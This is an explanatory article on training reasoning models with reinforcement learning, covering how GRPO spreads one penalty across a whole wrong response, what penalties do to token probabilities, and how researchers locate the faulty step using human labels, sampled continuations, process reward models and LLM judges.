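# Penalising only the faulty step when training reasoning models

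## How reasoning models are trained by reward, and why one penalty covers the whole response

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Much of this ability comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. The program usually checks only the final answer. A failed attempt may contain a long stretch of sound reasoning and a single bad step, but the usual algorithm makes the whole response less likely. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups proposed ways to find the bad step and apply the penalty there.

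For example, suppose a model is asked for the smallest value of x + 4/x when x is at least 3. It might recall the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, correctly derive that x + 4/x is never below 4, and answer 4. But equality needs x = 2, which the problem rules out. The right answer is 13/3, at x = 3. Only the last step is faulty, because it applies a known result where one of its conditions fails. The training algorithm, however, receives only the information that the final answer is wrong.

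### How a model writes a response

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model uses the extended text to compute the next set of probabilities. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) describes this in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and moving to the next state means appending that token. The model is the policy, written π with weights θ, because it assigns probabilities to actions.

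A response is one complete attempt at a problem, reasoning and answer together (papers also say "rollout" or "trajectory"). Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability is a sum, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. For a prompt x and a response y of T tokens, the sum is

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

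The sum has one term per token. A training algorithm could give each term its own weight, but the usual algorithm gives them all the same weight. How much this matters depends partly on the length of the response. In the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) puts typical responses at about 500 tokens for grade-school word problems and 10,000 to over 30,000 for hard competition mathematics.

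Single tokens are too small to be usefully judged right or wrong, so researchers group them into spans. A span is a run of consecutive tokens, such as a step or a section, that an algorithm treats as a unit. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines steps as blocks of consecutive tokens that together make up the whole response.

### How the response gets its score

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from DeepSeek, learned almost entirely from rewards of this kind. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), its rewards came from fixed rules that matched answers or executed code, plus a check that the response followed the required format. Outcome rewards are easy to compute, and when the correct answer is known, there is little room for dispute about them.

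A process reward depends on the quality of the individual reasoning steps, which are often scored by a process reward model (PRM), a separate model trained for that purpose. The distinction between process and outcome rewards predates current reasoning models. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) separates final-answer error, the share of wrong answers, from trace error, which concerns mistakes in the reasoning. Its experiments with word problems suggested that outcome feedback is the label-efficient choice when only the answer matters, but that sound reasoning requires process feedback or an approximation of it.

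### How the score changes the model

The algorithm that turns scores into changed weights is a policy gradient method. For every token in a sampled response there is a direction in the space of weights that makes that token more probable in its context, and the algorithm moves the weights along that direction by an amount that depends on how well things went:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

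Here y_t is the token at position t, y_<t is all the tokens before it, and A_t is a number called the advantage. A positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most of the algorithms in use differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit the size of the update.

The simplest estimate is the raw reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which works but is noisy. Subtracting a baseline, roughly the model's expected reward on the problem, reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the update. It also makes the penalty possible, because with raw rewards a wrong response would have a weight of zero and so would not affect the update.

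Where should the baseline come from? Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network to predict the eventual reward from any point in a partial response, so different tokens of one response can have different advantages. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives two reasons for dropping that network. It is typically about as large as the model in training, with the memory and computing costs that this implies. It is also hard to make accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the last one. GRPO instead samples a group of G responses to the same problem, with rewards r_1 to r_G, and measures each against the group:

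$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token of response i then receives the same A_i. The token-level loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{\sum_t m_{i,t}\,\rho_{i,t}\,A_i}{\sum_t m_{i,t}}, \qquad \rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

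Here ρ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the response. It starts at 1, where the gradient of each token's term equals the policy gradient above. The full algorithm also clips ρ, so a token stops contributing to the gradient once an update has moved its probability far enough in the intended direction.

The remaining symbol, m, is the loss mask, a list containing a zero or a one for each token. A zero removes its token from the training loss. The prompt and the response form one long sequence, and in ordinary training the mask puts zeros on the prompt so that the model does not learn to predict it. The mask can also put zeros on part of a response, and some methods for confining a penalty need little more than that.

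GRPO can also give tokens in the same response different advantages. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version with process rewards, in which a PRM scores each step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. However, DeepSeek-R1-Zero used outcome scoring, and most later work starts from that version.

### One penalty for 300 tokens

Suppose the model writes four responses to one problem, each 100 tokens long. One is correct and three are wrong. In each wrong response, the first 60 tokens are sound reasoning, and the last 40 contain the error and the reasoning based on it.

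The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. For rewards of this right-or-wrong kind, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, give a closed form. If μ is the share of correct responses in the group, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

A correct response then has advantage (1 − μ)/σ and a wrong one has −μ/σ. With μ = 0.25, σ is about 0.433, so every token of the correct response gets 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and every token of the three wrong responses gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. (Some versions of GRPO don't divide by σ, so the values are +0.75 and −0.25, but the pattern is the same.) The penalty applies to 300 tokens, including 180 that come before the first error.

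Mishra and colleagues prove that this uniformity follows from the set-up. When the only reward comes at the end, the reward still to come is the same from every position in the response. The baseline is a single number for the whole group, so the difference between the two is also the same for every token. GRPO therefore distinguishes good responses from bad ones, but not good tokens from bad ones within a response. A solution with one slip near the end gets the same penalty as a hopeless attempt, which is Han and colleagues' opening complaint.

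Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which parts of a response caused its success or failure. It has been part of reinforcement learning from early on, yet outcome rewards have worked well. The defence of GRPO is that the errors average out. A step that really helps will appear more often in correct responses than in wrong ones, so over enough samples its rewards outweigh its penalties. In the four-response example, the errors cancel if all four responses open with the same 60 tokens. Those tokens receive +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which sums to zero, so the update leaves the shared opening unchanged.

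The problem arises when the openings differ. Suppose the three wrong responses began along another valid route, which the correct response did not take. Nothing then offsets the −0.58, so the model becomes less likely to try that route again, even though one better step at token 61 might have finished the proof. Liu and colleagues discuss both cases and count even the first as a loss, because conflicting signals cancel on steps that deserved encouragement. Averaging would eventually correct the second case too, but only if the model keeps sampling the route and sometimes completes it. Zhang calls the uniform advantage a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter responses, which seems about right. In longer responses, each bad step causes more correct tokens to be penalised.

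### How often the sign is wrong

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch to motivate a training method that scores steps separately. They sampled 1,000 solutions to problems from a standard mathematics training set. The solutions came from Qwen3-8B, an open Alibaba model with about 8 billion parameters, in its non-thinking mode, which omits the long preliminary reasoning the model can also produce. They split each solution into steps and had each step judged on its own.

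The judge was another language model, which they do not name. An LLM judge of this kind is a language model prompted to assess a response or to point out its faulty step. For each step it received the problem, the true answer, the earlier steps and the step in question, and it returned a one-word verdict, correct or incorrect. The published counts cover 997 of the 1,000 solutions:

| Final answer | Verdict on the steps | Responses | Steps | Steps with the wrong sign |
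|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | All correct | 194 | 1,012 | 0 |
| Right | At least one wrong | 194 | 916 | 350 |
| Wrong | All correct | 18 | 101 | 101 |
| Wrong | At least one wrong | 591 | 3,151 | 1,521 |

In the responses with wrong answers, 1,622 of 3,252 steps (49.9%) were correct but would still be penalised. In the responses with right answers, 350 of 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong but would be rewarded. Half of the responses with right answers contained at least one wrong step.

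The 49.9% figure should be treated with caution. The prompt told the judge to assume that earlier steps were correct, so a step that does flawless arithmetic on a false intermediate result counts as correct. Many of those 1,622 steps may therefore come after the solution had already failed, and whether they deserve protection is debatable. A step can also be correct without helping to solve the problem. The 18 responses with a wrong answer but no step marked wrong suggest that the judge missed some errors, although a cut-off response or a garbled answer line could also explain them.

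A stricter count includes only the correct prefix, which is every step before the first error. The first error is the earliest step that is wrong given the problem and the steps before it. Liu and colleagues examined 3,000 wrong responses they had collected during training. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the first error, and the correct prefix made up 34% of the steps on average. They used other problems and did not restrict themselves to the same model, so the gap between 34% and 49.9% is only a rough guide to how many "correct" steps come after a mistake.

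Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, estimated without a judge what share of penalised steps were correct. They studied search agents, models that answer a question by querying a search engine over several rounds. They counted an intermediate step as likely correct if every document it retrieved also appeared in some successful response to the same question. By this test, 43.97% of the penalised intermediate steps of Qwen2.5-7B were likely correct, and more of these were in the early rounds. Retrieving the right documents is only a loose stand-in for reasoning well, but the figure is of the same order as the earlier one, which came from a different method and task.

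### Finding the fault and confining the penalty

Much of the penalty lands on sound steps. To exempt those steps, a method has to locate the error, and it can get the location wrong. In the four-response example, the error starts at token 60. A judge that places it at token 40 leaves 20 good tokens under the penalty, and one that places it at token 80 leaves the first 20 bad tokens unpenalised. Locating the error is a matter of reading mathematics, and one could study it without training anything.

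Even perfect knowledge of which step is faulty would not settle how to confine the penalty to it. One option is to mask the 60 good tokens of each wrong response out of the loss. If the loss averages over only the unmasked tokens, as in the formula above, the remaining 40 each count two and a half times as much as before and carry the whole penalty. If the loss still divides by 100, the total penalty shrinks to 40% of its former size, and the group as a whole now reinforces more than it discourages. Another option is to give the good tokens a positive advantage, which rewards the model for starting well even when it finishes badly.

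## What a penalty does to the tokens it falls on

Masking the good tokens of a wrong response spares them a penalty, and rewarding them reverses it. How much either change is worth depends on what the penalty was doing, which a calculation for a single token makes clear. At each position, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

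$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose the model draws token y. The log of its probability is z_y minus the log of the sum, and differentiating with respect to each logit gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} 1 - p_y & \text{if } v = y \\ -p_v & \text{if } v \neq y \end{cases}$$

The policy gradient multiplies this by the advantage A. With step size η, the drawn token's logit changes by ηA(1 − p_y) and every other token's logit changes by −ηA p_v. If A is negative, the drawn token's logit falls and all the others rise, each in proportion to its current probability. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) derives the same expression for GRPO and shows that flipping the sign of the advantage exactly reverses the update. Marking a response wrong instead of right therefore reverses the direction of its update and otherwise changes only the size.

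### Where the freed probability goes

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the advantage is −1. The step size is 1, far larger than in real training, to make the changes visible. The last column gives the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread.

| | a | b | c | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.80 |
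| After penalising a | 0.594 | 0.280 | 0.127 | 0.93 |
| After penalising c | 0.832 | 0.144 | 0.024 | 0.52 |

If tokens a, b and c have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, penalising a changes their logits by −0.3, +0.2 and +0.1. Token a loses about 0.106 of probability, and three quarters of that goes to b. Penalising c instead changes the logits by +0.7, +0.2 and −0.9. Token a then gains 0.132, which is more than c loses, and the rest comes from b, which wasn't penalised. The logit of b rises, but the logit of a rises more, and only the differences between logits matter. For small steps, a token v that wasn't drawn gains probability only if p_v + p_y, where y is the penalised token, is larger than the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. When c is penalised, b doesn't meet this condition, because p_b + p_c is 0.3 and the sum of the squares is 0.54.

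This concentration of probability on the most likely output is called the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proves that the most probable remaining output always gains, and finds that the effect is stronger when the penalised output was less likely. Researchers disagree about whether this is harmful. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the dynamic "rich-get-richer" and argues that it takes probability away from less likely but valid lines of reasoning. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, consider the same proportional shift useful because it moves probability towards alternatives that the model already rates as plausible.

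Whether a penalty raises or lowers entropy seems to depend on which token it falls on. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested this by multiplying the advantages of the most and least probable 20% of tokens by 5 or by 0.2 during training. Heavier penalties raised entropy when they fell on likely tokens and lowered it when they fell on unlikely ones.

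Since the model samples its own responses, most of the tokens in them had a high probability. Many were nearly certain, and the factor 1 − p_y makes the penalty's effect on these very small. In the set-up above, a token with probability 0.99 has its logit lowered by only 0.01. A penalty on a whole response therefore has little effect on routine algebra and grammar. It has the most effect on unlikely tokens, which may be part of the error or of a correct but unusual step.

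### Overlapping responses and groups with no right answer

The calculation so far assumes that the logits at one position can change independently, but training changes weights that every position in every response shares, so a penalty on one response can lower the probability of another. The simplest case is a right and a wrong response that open with the same tokens, where the two updates add up. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove more generally that if the loss weights all tokens in the group equally and the algorithm makes one update per batch, GRPO in effect gives each shared token the average reward of the responses that share it.

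A shared opening loses probability whenever its success rate is below the group's. Suppose four of eight responses are right, but only one of the three that share an opening is right. The advantages on that opening are +1, −1 and −1, which sum to −1, so the opening becomes less likely even though a correct response begins with it.

Sullivan and Koller built a toy version of this trap, in which the small language model GPT-2 chose left or right four times. One path earned a reward of 1, the other paths with the same first step earned −1, and all remaining paths earned 0.7. Models trained with GRPO found the best path early on, but none of the five runs produced it in the last 50 training steps. When Sullivan and Koller divided each token's loss by the number of responses sharing it, the best path made up 75% of the samples. The trap is artificial, and it is often sensible to make an opening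 less likely when the current model usually fails after it. In real training with groups of six responses, all but 12 of 6,700 groups contained responses that began the same way, although a single shared token is enough to count.

When every response in a group is wrong, all the rewards are 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0. As Mishra and colleagues point out, the problem then adds nothing to the gradient. This happens often on hard problems. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, all eight responses in a group are wrong with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. Those responses may contain long correct prefixes and obvious errors, which GRPO doesn't use but a reward for individual steps could.

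### Why undeserved penalties can average out

The defence of whole-response rewards, that their errors average out over enough samples, has a precise form. Training aims to raise J, the expected reward, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

An estimate that replaces the expectation with sampled responses is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples equals the true gradient. Subtracting a fixed baseline b leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities at each position always sum to 1:

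$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_v \pi_\theta(v) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

For example, suppose a model starts a problem by factorising half the time and by substituting the other half. Both steps are valid, but factorising leads to a right answer 30% of the time and substituting only 10%. The average success rate is 20%, so if advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation, a right response has an advantage of 0.8 and a wrong one −0.2. The average advantage is 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.2 = +0.10 for factorising and −0.10 for substituting. Factorising therefore becomes more likely, even though it is penalised in the seven out of ten responses where it leads to a wrong answer.

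This is consistent with Mishra and colleagues' uniform-credit theorem, by which every token of a response has the same advantage when the only reward comes at the end. The theorem applies to a single sample. Across many samples, factorising and substituting occur in different mixtures of right and wrong responses, so their average advantages differ.

The drawback is high variance. The advantage of a response that starts by factorising has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.46, so it takes about 84 such responses for the mean to be two standard errors above zero. GRPO groups are often much smaller. Longer responses can increase the variance further. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, notes that the gradient of a T-token response is a sum of T terms, whose variance includes a covariance for each of the T(T − 1)/2 pairs. In the worst case, the variance grows with the square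 of the length. A response of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs, and one of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million. The worst case requires the reward to make these terms correlated, since without it the gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated. Jang adds that good rewards for single tokens would reduce the variance, but that in practice such rewards are often misspecified.

Masking removes some of this noise but can introduce bias. Suppose a mask exempts both opening steps whenever the response is wrong, because both are valid. Factorising now receives an average of 0.3 × 0.8 = +0.24 and substituting receives +0.08. Factorising still gains more, but the mask now encourages substituting, which deserved to be discouraged. The outcome gradient favours steps that help this model reach right answers, whereas a mask based on correctness protects valid steps whether they help or not. If the aim is sound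 reasoning, that might be an acceptable trade-off.

### Where GRPO departs from the unbiased gradient

The defence above applies to the plain outcome gradient, which GRPO's normalisations change in several ways. The mildest change comes from including the response's own reward in the group mean. When the responses are independent and each is scored on its own, this multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/G, a reduction of a quarter for a group of four, without changing its direction. A leave-one-out baseline, which averages only the other responses' rewards, removes the effect.

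Dividing by the standard deviation changes what the algorithm optimises. For right-or-wrong rewards and a success rate of p, the division multiplies a problem's gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This factor is 2 at a success rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5% or 95%, so very hard and very easy problems gain weight relative to the rest. With large groups, the algorithm follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p instead of the gradient of p.

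The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens in each response before it averages over responses. A token in a wrong response of 10,000 tokens therefore receives a hundredth of the penalty it would receive in a wrong response of 100 tokens, so training discourages long wrong responses less than short ones. The version that Sullivan and Koller analyse divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead.

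More serious trouble can arise when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) proves that for some such rewards, the GRPO update is not the gradient of any objective. A length reward that compares each response with the group's median length also depends on the other responses, and one such reward penalised correct derivations. Vollmer (2026) describes this case in *Think Twice*, the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models. A correct response earned 1 if it was no longer than the median correct response in its group and 0.5 if it was longer, while a wrong response earned 0. The algorithm then subtracted the group mean, so a longer correct response was penalised whenever that mean exceeded 0.5.

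Suppose 12 of 16 responses are correct, six of them short and six long, and that a short correct response earns a reward of 1, a long correct one 0.5, and an incorrect one 0. The mean reward is (6 + 3)/16 = 0.5625, so each long correct response has an advantage proportional to 0.5 − 0.5625, which is negative. If only 8 responses are correct, again half short and half long, the mean is 0.375 and the long correct responses have a positive advantage. Vollmer proves that their advantage turns negative once more than two thirds of the group is correct. Training then makes valid derivations less likely just because they are longer than average.

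Vollmer trained a 10-billion-parameter model for 78 steps with this reward. At steps 40, 50 and 78, the model scored 43.9%, 41.4% and 34.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 36.4%, 42.4% and 24.2% on the HMMT February 2026 mathematics competition. Vollmer attributes the decline to the negative advantages, because the model was already giving short answers at step 40, when it was still doing well. The remedy is one line of code that raises any negative advantage of a correct response to zero. The algebra is certain, but Vollmer did not repeat the run with this remedy, so the cause of the decline remains uncertain.

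### Training without penalties, and with nothing else

Penalties on correct steps do so much harm that one could consider dropping penalties altogether. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of doing so in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They sampled eight responses per question from models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and kept the questions with both right and wrong responses. For each question, they started from the original weights, made a single GRPO update and recorded how much the log-probability of the correct responses changed. They then repeated the update with all negative advantages set to zero.

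Under GRPO, the correct responses to some questions became only slightly more likely, or even less likely. Most of these responses gained far more when the penalties were removed. The small gains occurred where the wrong responses were nearly right, or had the right answer in the wrong format. Deng and colleagues explain this using the hidden vector, the list of numbers that summarises the text so far and from which the model computes the logits. If a wrong and a right response have similar hidden vectors at some point, lowering a token's logit in one tends to lower it in the other, even if the two texts don't match word for word. A follow-up on search agents, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), adds that wrong responses do more damage when the model assigns them low probability, which fits the factor 1 − p_y.

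Yet dropping the penalties made the trained model worse. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.1% after GRPO and 39.8% after training on positive advantages only. Removing the penalty only from the tokens that the theory marked as harmful gave 41.9%. This selective change also helped the other models. Qwen2.5-3B gained 2.4 points, but that whole gain comes from one small benchmark, where five more correct answers add 12.5 points. The one-update measurements are better evidence for selective penalties than these scores.

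Zhu and colleagues went to the other extreme and trained only on wrong responses. They used 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight responses per problem, and compared this with training only on right responses and with GRPO. They report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent, were:

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
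|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Right responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |

Penalties alone delivered nearly all of GRPO's gain on single attempts at MATH, and they preserved the variety that lets a model succeed within 256 attempts. Rewards alone reduced that variety. (The AIME set has 30 problems, so the difference between 50.0 and 53.3 is one problem.)

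This is hard to reconcile with the view that correct steps need protection, because training on wrong responses alone penalises every correct step in them. *TTPO* (2026) warns that such training lacks the updates from right responses that offset wrongful penalties in ordinary GRPO. The softmax calculation partly explains the result, since penalties barely change the steps the model is sure of. The starting model also matters. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode, penalties alone brought its MATH score to 94.0%, but the same model already scored 94.5% in its thinking mode, so much of the skill was already there and suppressing bad responses was enough to bring it out.

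The result did not carry over well to other models. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models with a different training set. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on wrong responses alone raised the training reward, though less than training on both right and wrong responses. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, training on either kind alone damaged the model's reasoning. With wrong responses alone, Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled characters, presumably because repeated penalties kept moving probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Of the weightings they tried on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving positive advantages half the weight of negative ones produced the best validation results.

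So penalties on wrong responses are useful, but they also hit some tokens that should be spared. In Deng and colleagues' measurements, near misses held back correct responses more than other wrong responses did. But *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that a model learns much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. A near miss consists mostly of sound steps, so its value as a training example depends on whether the penalty reaches the one faulty step.

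## How the faulty step is found and labelled

A training method that penalises only the faulty step needs a label marking where the fault begins in each wrong response. Researchers have obtained these labels from people, repeated sampling, other models and the model being trained. These sources differ in cost, accuracy and what counts as the fault.

### What counts as the fault

Suppose a model writes the three steps below for the earlier problem of finding the smallest value of x + 4/x when x is at least 3, where the answer is 13/3. The last column gives an invented success rate, the share of attempts that would reach the right answer if the model continued many times after that step. Before step 1 the rate is 60%.

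| Step | What the model writes | Correct? | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At x = 10 the expression is 10 + 4/10 = 10.5. | No, it is 10.4 | 60% |
| 2 | By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, x + 4/x is never below 4. | Yes | 15% |
| 3 | So the smallest value is 4. | No, equality needs x = 2 | 2% |

The first error is step 1, although nothing later depends on it. The root cause, meaning the error that produced the wrong answer, is step 3. The decisive step, where the success rate falls most, is step 2, a valid inequality that this model tends to misuse. A different step there would probably have led to the right answer, but penalising step 2 discourages the model from writing a valid inequality. A penalty that starts at the first error covers the whole response, while one that starts at the root cause covers only the last line.

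Most studies label the first error. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, count a step as wrong if it contains a miscalculation, an invalid deduction or a misapplied concept, or omits a necessary condition or justification. They stop at the first error because later steps are hard to judge. If a model finds x = 2 when x is really 3, the algebra that follows can be valid and still give wrong values. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, treat every step derived from a mistake as wrong too. The judge in Xie and colleagues' count instead assumed that earlier steps were correct. *MPBench* (2025), a test that includes images, scores finding the first error separately from finding all errors.

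These definitions are easy to mix up. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to find the originating error in its own solution. They warn it that a misreading of the problem can look fine for several steps, but they also tell it to stop at the first step it cannot justify. In the example above, the warning would lead the model to pick step 3, while the stopping rule would lead it to pick step 1.

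Their theory uses something closer to the decisive step. It treats a point s in a response as improvable if some next step y would raise the success rate by at least a threshold τ:

$$\max_y \,[\,Q(s,y) - V(s)\,] \ge \tau$$

Here V(s) is the success rate from point s, and Q(s, y) is the success rate once the model has also written step y. After step 2 in the example, V is 15%. If the model then noticed that the problem excludes x = 2, the rate might rise to 90%, a gain of 75 points. The point just before step 3 is therefore highly improvable, even though the largest fall in the success rate came one step earlier. A response can have several such points. Finding them exactly would take a lot of sampling, so in their experiments Samanta and colleagues look for the first error instead.

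Errors that the model later corrects are a hard case for all of these definitions. Suppose the model had followed step 1 with "wait, that should be 10.4". Step 1 would still be the first error, so penalising everything from there onwards would also penalise the correction, even though the model should keep correcting its errors. One could instead label the first error that the model never corrects, but then the judge would have to follow every error to the end of the response.

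Recoveries are common. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the success rate at many points along responses to problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, keeping only responses that ended in the right answer. Across six models, between 5% and 41% of these responses contained a sharp drop in the success rate, from which the model must have recovered. The rate rose steadily in only 15% to 45% of them. Some drops come from detours into an unpromising approach that contain no false statement, so they are not errors under ProcessBench's definition.

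### Human annotators

Human annotators labelled the first large sets of steps. Lightman and colleagues (2023) published PRM800K, a dataset of annotators' judgements on the steps of model-written solutions to competition problems. Researchers have since used the dataset to train process reward models.

Researchers also measure every other source of labels against human labels, but people find it hard to locate the faulty step. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and required them to pass an examination. The annotators still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators labelled each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five annotators chose the same step.

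Among the solutions kept, annotators agreed more often that a solution was correct than on where the error was in a faulty one. On Omni-MATH, which contains olympiad problems, the first three annotators were unanimous on 80.1% of the correct solutions but on only 47.8% of those with an error. Even on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, the first three agreed on the position of only 66.7% of the errors. When a model's label differs from a human one, the difference is therefore sometimes a matter of opinion.

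Labelling steps by hand takes too long to be used during training. Pandit and colleagues needed over 500 hours, including three rounds of review, to label 1,860 steps in 200 responses, or about 2.5 hours per response. A training batch might hold 256 responses, and if half of them were wrong, labelling those at the same rate would take about 320 hours. Each new batch would also need new labels, because the updated model writes new responses.

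### ProcessBench and its scoring

ProcessBench turns human labels into a test. It contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. The model under test receives a problem and a solution divided into numbered steps. It must return the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if all the steps are correct. The score combines two accuracies:

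$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Here a is the share of faulty solutions in which the model names exactly the right step, and b is the share of sound solutions that it accepts. A model that accepts everything has b = 100% but a = 0%, so it scores 0. A model with a = 30% and b = 90% scores 45%.

When only the faulty step is to be penalised, *a* matters more than *b*, because the answer check has already shown that the response is wrong and the judge only has to locate the error. Two judges with the same F1 can therefore differ considerably in how useful they are for training.

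### Success rates of sampled continuations

Math-Shepherd, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaced human labelling with sampling. A model generates several continuations from the end of each step, and the share that reach the right answer becomes the label for that step. The method needs only problems with known answers. Wang and colleagues used the labels to train a process reward model (PRM).

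Zheng and colleagues object that such a label depends on the model that writes the continuations, so it may not suit steps that another model wrote. They also point out that models often reach a right answer through wrong steps, which then receive good labels. Among ProcessBench solutions with a right answer, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, so the method is least reliable on the hardest problems. The Math-Shepherd PRM averaged 31.5 on ProcessBench, while a PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on the human labels of PRM800K averaged 56.5. The two PRMs started from different base models, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

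Bachmann and colleagues' measurements show that the success rate can be a poor guide to correctness. In one response, Qwen2.5-1.5B completed most of the hard part of a problem, but its success rate barely rose. The rate rose much more on an easy calculation near the end, because the model often got that calculation wrong. In 20% of the model's correct responses, the rate stayed close to zero until a late jump, which the researchers link to guessing. Labels based on the success rate would give most of the credit to the guess.

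These are weaknesses only if the aim is to find the first error. The decisive step is where this particular model loses its chance of success, which is exactly what sampled continuations measure. The obstacle is then the amount of compute needed. Bachmann and colleagues used 128 continuations per point, or 1,280 for a response of ten steps. Smaller samples are noisy. With eight continuations, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of 18 percentage points, compared with 4 points for 128, so a real drop from 60% to 40% would often go unnoticed.

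### Process reward models with a threshold

Once trained, a PRM can score every step of a response far more efficiently. Software then labels the first step that scores below a threshold as the first error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5 on ProcessBench. In its comparison, a PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels had a very low F1, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had large-scale step supervision, had the best result. The labelling problem therefore remains, but at an earlier stage, when the PRM is trained.

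PRMs also generalise poorly to harder problems. For two PRMs from the company Skywork, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. The larger PRM scored 70.8 there, but only 22.9 on OlympiadBench and 21.0 on Omni-MATH. This matters for training because a model learns most from problems it often fails, which tend to be the hard ones.

### LLM judges

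An LLM judge needs no special training and can reason about a step before judging it, which a typical PRM cannot do. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues tested several LLM judges on ProcessBench. GPT-4o averaged 61.9, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5 and OpenAI's o1-mini 87.9. With o1-mini's score that high, the benchmark had little room left to distinguish strong judges.

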